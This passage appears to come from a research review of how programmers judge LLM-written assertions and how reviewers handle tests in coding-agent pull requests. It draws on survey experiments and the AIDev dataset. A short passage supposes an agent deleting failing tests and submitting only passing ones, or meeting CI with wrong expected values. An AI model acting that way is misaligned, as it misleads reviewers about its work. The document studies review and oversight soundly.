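Participants in three of the experiments also had an advantage over code reviewers, because they knew that some of what they saw was wrong and their only task was to find it. Code reviewers get no such warning and may never open the test file.

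## How well do programmers judge assertions written by language models?

EvoSuite and Daikon base their assertions on what the code does when it runs. A language model can also use the documentation, so its wrong assertions are often plausible misreadings of the intended behaviour. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people recognise such misreadings. All 86 participants could read Python, and two-thirds were professional developers, whereas most of the older experiments used students.

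### The experiment

The participants judged postconditions, which are assertions about a function's result that should hold for every valid input, whereas each delivery-fee test checks a single order. A postcondition for the fee function could be that the fee is £0 if the total is at least £50, and £5 otherwise.

The functions came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI wrote to test code-writing models. Each has a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. Endres and colleagues had already asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to write postconditions for these functions. Kaufman and colleagues looked for functions with at least one correct and one incorrect postcondition, and discarded those where either was trivial or very long. This left 26 functions, each with one postcondition of each kind.

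A postcondition is correct if it never rejects a right result. Barr and colleagues would call such a postcondition "complete". It can still be weak, because it may also accept wrong results.

Each participant worked through ten items in an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. Each item showed a function with its docstring, one postcondition and, in four of the five conditions, a comment explaining the postcondition. Participants had to assume that the code was correct, judge whether the postcondition described the function accurately, rate how completely it did so, and give their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check, which left 737 answers, an average of between eight and nine per participant. They then excluded answers that took less than 20 seconds.

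### An error that nine in ten missed

One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Its correct postcondition requires every returned element to appear in both lists, and the returned list to be sorted and free of repeats. Of the participants who saw it, 92% recognised it as correct. The incorrect one was this:

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

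Here `ret` is the returned list, and `l1` and `l2` are the inputs. The assertion keeps each element of `l1` that is also in `l2` and occurs exactly once in `ret`. It then sorts those elements and checks that `ret` equals the sorted list.

If the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, so it requires [1, 1] and rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition recognised it as incorrect.

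The last clause, `ret.count(value) == 1`, counts repeats in the result, but the problem comes from repeats in the first list. The clause still looks like the check for repeats that the docstring calls for. The assertion also passes on both examples in the docstring, because the only repeated number in them is in a second list, where it causes no problem. A reader who tries the examples therefore has more reason to trust the assertion.

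Even the correct postcondition accepts an empty list whatever the inputs are, because an empty list has no element that could fail the check.

Kaufman and colleagues give separate figures for the three functions with the widest gap between the two versions and the two with the narrowest.

| Function | Recognised the correct postcondition | Recognised the incorrect postcondition |
| --- | --- | --- |
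| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |

The pattern is reversed for `match_parens`, where most participants rejected a correct assertion. Each percentage is based on few people, since about 720 answers across 52 postconditions is around 14 each on average. The figures for `common` appear to be 12 out of 13 people and 1 out of 10.

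### Accuracy, confidence and time

Across all 26 functions, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Both rates are close to those of the undergraduates who judged Daikon's invariants. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

Participants were about equally confident whether the postcondition was correct or incorrect, and whether they had judged it rightly or wrongly, with average ratings between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5. A team therefore could not use reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

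Response time was slightly more informative. Participants who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. For correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). The researchers infer that finding an error requires effort. But slower reviewers would not necessarily catch more errors, because a person who already suspects an error may spend the extra time confirming it.

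Participants were somewhat better at judging strength. They tended to rate a correct postcondition as a more complete description of the function when it could reject a larger share of faulty programs, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

### Did explanations help?

Kaufman and colleagues had designed the experiment to study comments. Before they analysed the data, they registered the hypothesis that a plain-English comment would help people judge an assertion, depending on its quality. The comments, which a model had also written, were of four kinds:

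- An exact comment says the same as the postcondition.
- An over-specified comment adds a requirement that the postcondition lacks.
- An under-specified comment leaves one out.
- An incorrect comment does both.

The under-specified comment for the correct postcondition of `common` mentioned that the elements come from both lists and are sorted, but not that they must be distinct.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Participants who read an exact comment took longer than those who had none (114.5 seconds against 94.3), presumably because they compared the comment with the code.

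Under-specified comments seem to have done harm. Programmers' odds of judging an assertion correctly were 42% lower with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037), while confidence was higher than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). The accuracy finding is less certain than the confidence finding because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments than with no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), but the researchers call this difference anecdotal.

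It is not very surprising that exact comments failed to help, because an exact comment on a wrong assertion restates the mistake in English. The reader no longer has to decode the Python, but still has to notice that the comment contradicts the docstring. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a review by Fok and Weld of experiments on AI advice, which concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Explanations can also make people rely more on an AI whether or not it is right, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026).

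Comments did help in an experiment where readers had no need to doubt them. *Viverra* (2026) gave workers on Mechanical Turk multiple-choice questions about C programs, some of which had plain-English comments translated from assertions that a tool had proved. Workers with the comments were more accurate on eight of the ten questions and answered faster overall. However, each question was built around one of the proved assertions, so a comment may have nearly given away the answer. The questions also tested whether workers understood the program rather than whether they could judge the assertion.

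### How ten programmers reasoned

To learn why people missed errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Seven were professionals, and nine had more than five years of experience. Each judged a postcondition for all five functions in the table above, with an exact comment each time. Three of the five were incorrect and two were correct. The researchers identified five strategies, which people often combined:

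- **Clause comparison:** matching each part of the assertion against a part of the documentation or code.
- **Logic walk-through:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
- **Positive examples:** trying an input and result that the assertion accepts.
- **Negative examples:** trying an input with a right result that the assertion rejects.
- **Intuition:** deciding that the assertion looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

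Clause comparison worked best when the mistake was an omission. The incorrect postcondition for `any_int` left out the requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers, and one participant noticed this immediately. The strategy is less useful for `common`, where each requirement has a matching clause but one clause doesn't do what it seems to.

A negative example, meaning a correct result that the assertion rejects, proves the assertion wrong. Participants used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they rejected a postcondition, but in 14 of those 18, another strategy had already made them suspect an error and they used the example to confirm it. Participants who thought an assertion was right only occasionally looked for a case that would break it, as one did with `match_parens`.

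Participants used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and were wrong in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 38. Some of that difference is probably because those judgements were harder, since people are more likely to rely on intuition when they cannot work out the answer.

The published counts also allow a comparison that Kaufman and colleagues do not make. The ten programmers rejected 29 postconditions and made 11 mistakes. Since 30 of the 50 postconditions were incorrect, they must have caught 24 of those (80%) and approved 15 of the 20 correct ones (75%). Survey participants caught 49% of the incorrect postconditions for the same five functions, with each function weighted equally. Having to justify their verdicts aloud to a researcher may have kept the ten from skimming. They were also fairly experienced, though experience made no visible difference in the survey. With so few people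 and no comparison group, the reason for the difference is unclear.

### What an approval is worth

A team can use the survey's two error rates to estimate how much it learns from a reviewer's approval. The estimate assumes that laboratory rates hold in practice, and no one has measured the result on real changes.

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who matches the average rates accepts 51% of the wrong ones, about 10, and 73.9% of the 80 right ones, about 59. So 10 of the 69 accepted assertions, about 15%, are wrong, and 21 of the 31 rejected assertions, about two-thirds, are right.

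With w (the share of assertions that are wrong) and the two error rates a and r defined as for the older experiments:

share of approved assertions that are wrong = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − r))

With a = 0.51 and r = 0.261, the result depends heavily on w.

| Wrong before review | Wrong among the approved | Right among the rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.5% | 91% |
| 20% | 15% | 68% |
| 60% | 51% | 26% |

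The first and middle rows are assumptions for illustration. The last row is realistic for some older models. *DeCon* (2025) reports that 59.6% of the distinct executable assertions that four models wrote for HumanEval were incorrect.

A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is right by about 1.45 (0.739 / 0.51), whatever the odds were before review. If 20% of assertions are wrong, approval raises the odds from 4:1 to 5.8:1. When errors are rare, confidence is already high and approval adds little to it.

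### Is the problem peculiar to AI?

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for why people judged right assertions more accurately than wrong ones. People may be inclined to accept what an AI suggests, or it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

The first explanation resembles automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. In a study cited in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), novice programmers assumed that model-written code was correct even after being warned that it might contain bugs.

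But the same gap appears where no AI is involved. Older studies of spreadsheet users, which *User Misconceptions* also cites, found that people were far more likely to judge a wrong value right than a right value wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found the same gap in a task much like judging postconditions, in which 62 people checked sets of formal rules for robots playing capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game and, if not, whether the rules ruled out every plan or allowed some that lost.

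Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They usually judged valid rules correctly but were usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The 13 people familiar with formal logic scored somewhat better but were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also presented some rules in English instead of symbols. Participants preferred the English, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. The comments in the 2026 experiment also failed to help.

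Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Somebody who checks the wrong `common` assertion only against the docstring's examples makes the same mistake, because a few passing cases don't show that a claim holds for every input. This favours the explanation that errors are hard to see, whoever wrote the statement. Kaufman and colleagues did not vary the supposed author of an assertion, so we can't tell from their data how much trust in AI contributes to the errors.

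An expert can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers, who had experience with Lean (a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check), reviewed 300 Lean specifications against their English descriptions without help from a model. The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors, but only three of the five that turned up in attempts to prove theorems about the specifications. The 14 don't include any errors that both the reviewer and the proof attempts missed.

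Proof attempts were poor at catching a different kind of error. For nine of the 14, the researchers had already proved that an executable check agreed with the specification, because both were wrong in the same way. They found these nine only by comparing the specification with its description.

### Students who test with a model

In other recent experiments, people wrote tests with a model's help, and researchers counted the wrong tests that remained. The results look better than the survey would suggest.

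Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, gave 30 master's students an hour to find planted faults in a Java library. The students could use any model, and most used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. They could read the documentation and run the library but could not see its source code. For each fault, they had to submit a test that failed. A test with a wrong expected value also fails, so students had to decide whether each failure was due to a fault in the library or a mistake in the test.

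The researchers ran all the tests on a correct version of the library and compared the results with those of 48 students who had done the same task by hand more than a decade earlier.

| | With a model | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests submitted | 1,780 | 1,301 |
| Tests that wrongly failed on the correct library | 153 (8.6%) | 130 (10.0%) |
| Wrong tests per student, average | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Planted faults found per student, average | 6.5 | 3.7 |

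The rate of wrong tests was about the same in both groups, but the students with a model wrote more than twice as many tests each and so left nearly twice as many wrong ones. A reviewer would have had more tests to check and more errors to find. One student wrote 31 tests that exercised similar classes that come with Java instead of the library.

With a generator as bad as the ones in *DeCon*, the survey's rates would leave about half the approved assertions wrong, far more than 9%. The library differs from the HumanEval functions, and the students' models may have given them better suggestions. But the students could also run the tests. Most of the library worked, so a wrong expected value would usually make a test fail, giving them a reason to look again. The survey participants had to find the error by reading.

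In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), every participant who asked ChatGPT for a complete set of tests in one go had to repair the tests by hand, mostly by correcting expected values. Models' errors in tests tend to be in these values. *Nexus* (2025) examined tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote from descriptions, and found that 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output across six sets of problems.

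Tests written by newer models may need less repair. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) had 18 students write tests for two small Java programs from a list of requirements. Ten used a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and eight used a tutor that suggested what to test but wrote no code. On average, 0.3% of the assistant group's tests were erroneous on the first program and 2.6% on the second, compared with 0.0% and 11.0% for the tutor group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

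Only half of the assistant group ran any tests or looked at the results for the first program, and 60% did for the second, compared with 87.5% of the tutor group for each program. The low error rate in the assistant group is therefore probably due more to the models than to the students' checking. If so, it is weak evidence of how these students would handle a wrong test.

### From the survey to an agent's tests

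Kaufman and colleagues did not set out to compare correct and incorrect assertions. They noticed the gap early in the analysis and then examined it, so the finding is exploratory, and nobody has yet repeated it. The gap is too large to be an accident of analysis (p < 0.001), and the older experiments also support it. The exact figure of 49% is less certain. On the five functions with published results, the share of people who caught the error ranged from 10% to 82%, and a different set of 26 functions could easily have given a higher or lower average.

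The researchers also kept only functions for which a model had written at least one wrong postcondition, and these functions may be harder to describe than ordinary code. The items were evenly split between right and wrong, and a reviewer who expects most tests to be right might be quicker to approve them.

The age of the models affects the number of errors that reach a reviewer more than it affects the two error rates. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reports that tests written by a recent model were no weaker than human-written ones by four methods of evaluation, though strength is not the same as correctness. Kaufman and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because their survey measured human understanding. That seems fair for a given mistake, but newer models may make different ones. If they avoid clumsy mistakes, the remaining errors could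 be harder to see than those in the survey.

The survey was probably harder in one respect than reviewing ordinary tests, which usually give one input and one result. Participants had about twice the odds of judging a postcondition correctly if it contained a simple arithmetic equality. That pattern came from an exploratory search, but it suggests that a line such as "an order of £50 costs £5 to deliver" may be easier to judge than the assertion for `common`. Tools such as TiCoder, which shows people generated tests to find out what they want a program to do, depend on people being able to judge single examples.

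In another respect the survey was easier, because participants knew that the code was correct. They could check an assertion against the docstring or the code, and a wrong assertion contradicted both. A reviewer of an agent's change cannot assume that the code is correct, because it may contain the same mistake as the test, as in the delivery-fee example. Charoosaei and colleagues cite research in which the share of faults that model-written tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when the models worked from faulty code.

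## How are tests in agent pull requests reviewed?

When an agent submits tests in a pull request, GitHub records the files changed, the comments people left, how long the request stayed open and whether the project accepted it. Several groups of researchers have analysed such records, and one group has surveyed reviewers about how they decide to approve an agent's work. These studies measured how many tests reach reviewers, how often people comment, and how far reviewers say they rely on tests. None measured whether reviewers catch wrong expected values, because none established which of the submitted tests were wrong.

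### The AIDev dataset

Most of the records come from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan published in 2025. It holds 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often use only the 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) breaks this subset down by month.

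| Agent | January–April 2025 | May | June | July | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 0 | 3,864 | 8,846 | 9,089 | 65% |
| Copilot | 1 | 919 | 1,952 | 2,098 | 15% |
| Devin | 2,459 | 951 | 673 | 679 | 14% |
| Cursor | 2 | 14 | 496 | 1,029 | 5% |
| Claude Code | 52 | 23 | 140 | 244 | 1% |

Three-quarters of these pull requests date from June and July 2025, and the newest are more than a year old. Agents released since then may write more tests and get more of them right, and reviewers have had another year to form habits. Most of the pull requests also come from Codex, so figures for individual agents, where available, are more useful than the totals.

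AIDev includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, for comparison, but the label is unreliable. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues removed 1,044 of them (16%) because they came from bot accounts or had descriptions that mentioned AI tools. A pull request from a developer who used an agent and didn't mention it would still count as human.

### What reaches the reviewer

Haque and colleagues counted a pull request as containing tests if it added or modified at least one test file. The share of such pull requests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Nearly all of the increase from June to July came from Codex, whose share rose from 39% to 58%. The combined share for the other four agents, calculated from the monthly figures, was about 38% in both months.

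The share also depends on the task. Agents changed tests in 30% to 58% of the pull requests that added a feature, depending on the agent, but in only 27% to 46% of those that fixed a bug. More than half of every agent's bug fixes changed no tests, although GitHub's guide for reviewers asks for a new test that fails on the old behaviour whenever an agent changes non-trivial logic.

Changes with tests were larger than those without. The table gives medians for closed pull requests, listing the figure for those without tests first.

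| Agent | Lines changed | Hours open | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 39 / 133 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 86% / 85% |
| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.5 / 24.1 | 54% / 57% |
| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.4 / 38.7 | 61% / 44% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.6 / 7.0 | 76% / 72% |
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.0 / 4.2 | 71% / 72% |

Tests explain only part of the extra size, because test files account for less than half of the changed lines in a typical pull request with tests. These pull requests also stayed open longer, except for Codex's. Haque and colleagues read this as a sign of more human intervention, but they did not adjust for size, and a larger change may wait longer before anyone looks at it. Projects accepted pull requests with and without tests at similar rates, except for Devin's.

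A typical Codex pull request with tests changed 133 lines and closed about half a minute after it opened, and projects merged 85% of these pull requests. Nobody can check 133 lines in that time, so whoever accepted the changes either read them beforehand, perhaps in Codex's own interface, or did not read them carefully.

Codex pull requests linked to an issue stayed open longer. Those with tests were open for a median of 18 hours, and projects merged 82% of them. But in AIDev, at most one pull request in seven is linked to an issue, so for most pull requests a reviewer would have to find the original request elsewhere.

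Tests often change after the agent submits them. Haque and colleagues looked at pull requests where all the test files had arrived with the initial submission. Later commits modified those files in 34% of Claude Code's pull requests, 39% of Cursor's, 45% of Copilot's and 59% of Devin's, but only 4% of Codex's. These revisions may include corrected expected values, repairs after a CI failure or renames that a reviewer asked for. Haque and colleagues could not reliably tell whether a person or the agent had made them.

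### How agents' tests compare with people's

Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, compared 6,582 agent pull requests from AIDev with 3,122 human ones, all from projects with at least 500 stars. Tests appeared in 42.9% of the agent pull requests and 40.0% of the human ones, a difference too small to matter in practice (an odds ratio of 1.13). The researchers do not describe removing agent pull requests mislabelled as human, and leaving them in would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But if 16% of the human group really came from agents, correcting for this would lower the human figure only to about 39%.

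The larger difference is in the share of test code. In pull requests with tests, test code made up 40% of the changed lines when an agent was involved and 23% when none was. This is mostly because the human pull requests had about twice as many other lines. The published totals work out to about 410 test lines per agent pull request and 380 per human one. These averages depend heavily on a few huge changes, but they suggest that reviewers have about as many test lines to read in an agent's pull request as in a human's.

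More of those lines are new, however. The researchers read 339 agent pull requests with tests and 294 human ones.

| Alongside a change to production code | Agent | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added new tests | 68% | 55% |
| Modified existing tests | 21% | 44% |
| Deleted tests | 1% | 5% |

This fits the earlier finding from Java projects that agents delete and modify tests less often than people do. It also means that reviewers of agents' tests less often have an older version to compare with. Some developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed gave the lack of an older version as one reason tests are hard to review.

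Milanese and colleagues also compared test quality by counting test smells, which are patterns that tend to make a test hard to understand or maintain, such as an unexplained number in an assertion or a test that does nothing. Using a tool that detects ten smells, they checked the test files before and after each pull request and found negligible differences between agents and people. For agents, the published table gives identical figures for two smells, to three decimal places, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. Smells concern how a test is written, so the £50 test would have the same smells whether it expected a fee of £5 or £0.

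Coverage has the same limitation, as the delivery-fee example showed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* also used AIDev and found that agents changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests that altered code under test. Tests most consistently missed error-handling code, which runs only when something goes wrong, with miss rates of up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python. A reviewer can use this to decide where to look for missing tests.

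These figures cover only submitted tests. An agent may also write tests while it works and delete them before it opens the pull request. The shop's agent might have tried a £50 order in a throwaway script, seen a £5 fee and taken that as confirmation. If it never committed the script, the pull request contains no record of that check. An agent may therefore check its code thoroughly and still submit no tests. It may also write ten tests, delete the seven that fail and submit the three that pass, although the reviewer would learn more from the seven.

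### What people leave on the record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted who had commented on each AIDev pull request. Commenters included AI reviewers, tools such as CodeRabbit that read a change and post comments on it. They found no recorded review on 61.38% of the agent pull requests.

They also compared agents with people in the projects where AIDev has pull requests from both. The table shows their counts as shares of all pull requests.

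| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| AI reviewers and people | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Any person involved | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The 61% figure reflects differences between projects more than how people treat agents. About 74% of agent pull requests outside the shared projects have no recorded review. In the shared projects, only 29% have none, a lower rate than for people's own changes, and reviewers commented on about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

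Whether a person or an agent wrote the change made more difference to who else commented. When people commented on another person's change, they were usually the only reviewers, but on an agent's change an AI reviewer had usually commented too. That comment may not be a second opinion, because the AI reviewer can be the agent that wrote the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues assembled a separate collection of review conversations from 300 projects, in which 928 conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on an agent's code. In 94% of these, the same agent had written the code.

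As with the older comment counts, someone may have read a change without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that somebody approved without writing a word, because they could not distinguish silent approval from no review. The person who gave the agent the task may also have read the code before the pull request existed.

Even so, projects merged many of these pull requests without a recorded review. The merge rates from Haque and colleagues imply that projects merged roughly 70% of the pull requests in the subset. Only 39% had a recorded review, so projects must have merged about 10,000 or more without one. In those cases, a later developer cannot tell from the record whether anyone checked a particular test.

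A comment doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code carefully. Duma and colleagues used text patterns to sort the 11,118 human comments on agent pull requests. They classed 28% as steering the agent, meaning instructions such as a request to fix a formatting failure, and 7% as commands to automatic systems. They called the remaining 65% human review, but this group includes "lgtm" (looks good to me), "thanks" and notices that a change has been merged. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism but gave up because annotators kept disagreeing. Steering made up less than 2% of human comments on human pull requests in the shared projects.

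Steering comments can contain judgements about the code. The patterns that identify them look for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix", "test" or "update". If the shop's reviewer had written "@copilot fix the £50 test, delivery should be free", the comment would count as steering, although it would be the most valuable comment on that change. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the patterns had sorted 96.5% of them as intended, but the categories separate kinds of interaction and don't record whether a comment contains a judgement about the code.

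### Comments on agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines what people write in code reviews, using 278,790 conversations from 2022 to November 2025 that were attached to particular lines of code. People started 116,874 of these conversations about human-written code and 6,519 about an agent's code. A language model sorted the first comment of each conversation into one of nine types, and its labels agreed closely with those one researcher gave a sample of 383 (a kappa of 0.85).

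Human reviewers told agents what to do more often than they told human authors, and less often asked why they did something. Comments seeking to understand the code made up 31% of people's first comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code. Suggestions with neither a question nor a criticism made up 12% on human-written code and 33% on agents' code. This agrees with the steering that Duma and colleagues found in different data.

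The difference could affect how often people discover a wrong test. When a reviewer asks a question to understand a test, such as "Why does a £50 order pay for delivery?", a human author who has talked to the owner might realise the mistake while trying to answer. An agent working from the same request can also reconsider its reading, but it may instead defend that reading fluently. Zhong and colleagues' data do not show which happens more often.

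They also found that conversations about agents' code ran 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments, a difference of about 0.2 comments. Some of the extra length comes from the agent's replies, which are not always useful. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said that it could not open pull requests. The extra length is therefore poor evidence of extra scrutiny. A related code change followed directly, with no exchange between the reviewer and an AI, in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code and 17.5% of those about agents' code.

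One of the nine types covers comments about adding, updating or fixing tests. People wrote such comments more often than AI reviewers did. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or code improvement, leaving less than 5% for tests and everything else. But comments are classified by their subject, not by the file they are attached to, so a comment that a test's assertion is wrong could count as a defect comment.

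Reviewers can suggest edits by writing replacement lines that the author can accept. AI reviewers made 88,011 such suggestions, of which 833 concerned testing. Authors adopted 7.6% of the testing suggestions, against 16.6% of all AI suggestions. Human reviewers made 25,673 suggestions, and the listed types other than testing add up to that full total, which would mean that no person in 300 projects suggested an edit to a test. It is more likely that the model classified those edits as code improvement, or that the researchers left out types with few cases.

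Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 comments on particular lines in 3,177 agent pull requests and identified 12 recurring themes, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Besides whether the code worked, reviewers frequently raised documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security. So people do discuss tests when they review agents' changes, but a comment under the testing theme could be either a request for another test or an objection to an expected value.

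### The £50 test in these records

If the shop's change had been in AIDev, Haque and colleagues would have counted a pull request with tests, and Milanese and colleagues would have counted new tests alongside production code, with few smells. The coverage researchers would have found that every changed line runs. All of these results would be the same if the agent had written `>=` and expected a fee of £0. The review comments would differ only if a reviewer noticed the mistake, and even then the researchers' categories would not show that the comment was about an expected value.

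Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong tests requires two counts:

share caught = wrong tests that reviewers objected to / wrong tests that reviewers received

The published figures give neither count. Charoosaei and colleagues' method could supply the second one, at least for old pull requests. A researcher could take changes whose production code later turned out to be faulty, run the agent's original tests on the repaired code, and mark the tests that fail there but passed on the faulty code. The researcher would need to check these failures by hand, since a changed requirement can also make a test fail. The review comments on those tests would show how many of the errors reviewers noticed before the merge. The sample would miss errors that reviewers caught and had corrected before the merge, so the researcher would have to look for those separately in the revisions.

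### What reviewers say about tests as evidence

Records can't show why someone approved a change. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 developers from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were mainly AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* evidently reports on the same 239 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Respondents answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests.

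| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reason to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main reason to approve: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Main reason to approve: an explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
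| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers report looking at an agent's tests more than a human's but relying on them less. Of the 239 reviewers, 44 chose tests as their main reason to approve a human's change but their own reasoning as the main reason to approve an AI's, and only six did the reverse. Rahman and colleagues see no contradiction, because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough reason to accept it. They note that an AI-written test may repeat an incorrect assumption in the code, as the £50 test did.

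Reviewers who reason through the critical cases would catch that mistake only if they work from the request and not from the code. Many respondents seem aware that they need knowledge from outside the code. Among the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 64 (40.5%) mentioned missing project context, such as unwritten business rules, and 25 (15.8%) mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests.

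Some respondents said they had changed their habits. One wrote, "I stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions", and now checks tests most closely, because AI produces them in bulk with invented data or with assertions that are true by construction. Of the 200 substantive answers about changed practice, 125 mentioned deeper checking of some kind, which could mean running the code or testing edge cases as well as reading tests.

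Other answers suggest the opposite. Before they start reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% of respondents said they require passing CI or tests, the most common requirement. If changed behaviour had no tests, 51% said they would postpone or skip the review. An agent can meet both conditions with passing tests whose expected values are wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing respondents were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation when CI passes. This table shows the share who were likely or very likely to accept each kind.

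| Kind of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The researchers class new tests as low-risk, along with cleanup and documentation, and most respondents seem to agree. But when a test covers existing behaviour, passing CI shows only that the test matches what the code does now. Three in five respondents would probably accept an AI's new tests on that evidence alone, although fewer than one in four name tests as their main reason for approving an AI's change.

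### Do reviewers act on their distrust?

These are self-reports, and they may well exaggerate the difference between human and AI authors. In the acceptance questions, the one about AI always followed the one about people, which encourages respondents to contrast the two, and the AI question also asked about additional human explanation. The researchers therefore treat the gaps in the second table as upper limits on the effect of authorship. They emailed up to 3,873 developers, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses, so at most about 7% of those they emailed replied. Developers with strong feelings about AI-written changes were probably more likely to respond.

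The 2025 records show little of the distrust reported in the survey. In the shared projects, people commented on 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones. The survey and the records are only loosely comparable, because the survey came later and many of its respondents work elsewhere. Distrust might also lead people to read more slowly or carefully, which comment counts would not measure.

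Experiments address the question more directly by showing people the same code under different labels. Their results are mixed, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. In a study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes labeled as machine-written, though the code came from an older repair tool, not a language model. In a study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more and repaired it better.

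In the largest of these experiments, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code, and varied the label and the complexity of the code. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Kaufman and colleagues had left open whether people miss errors in model-written assertions because they trust AI or because the errors are hard to see. These results favour the second explanation, though they may not carry over to assertions because the experiment tested revisions to code.

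## What helps a reviewer judge a test?

If reviewers miss wrong tests because the errors are hard to see, warning them that an agent wrote the code will probably not help much. They need aids that make the errors easier to see. The table sorts these aids by whether they can expose a weak test or a wrong one.

| Aid | Weak test | Wrong test | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage shown in the review | Only where no test runs the code | No | Randomised experiment at Google |
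| Surviving mutants shown in the review | Yes | No, and a wrong test can hide a useful clue | Comparison of files at Google |
| Tests rewritten to be easier to read | Sometimes | Only if the reviewer knows the request | Experiments on related tasks |
| Separate review of the tests | Possibly | Possibly | Comment counts |
| Question about the source of each expected value | No | Yes, if the reviewer answers from the request | Proposal |

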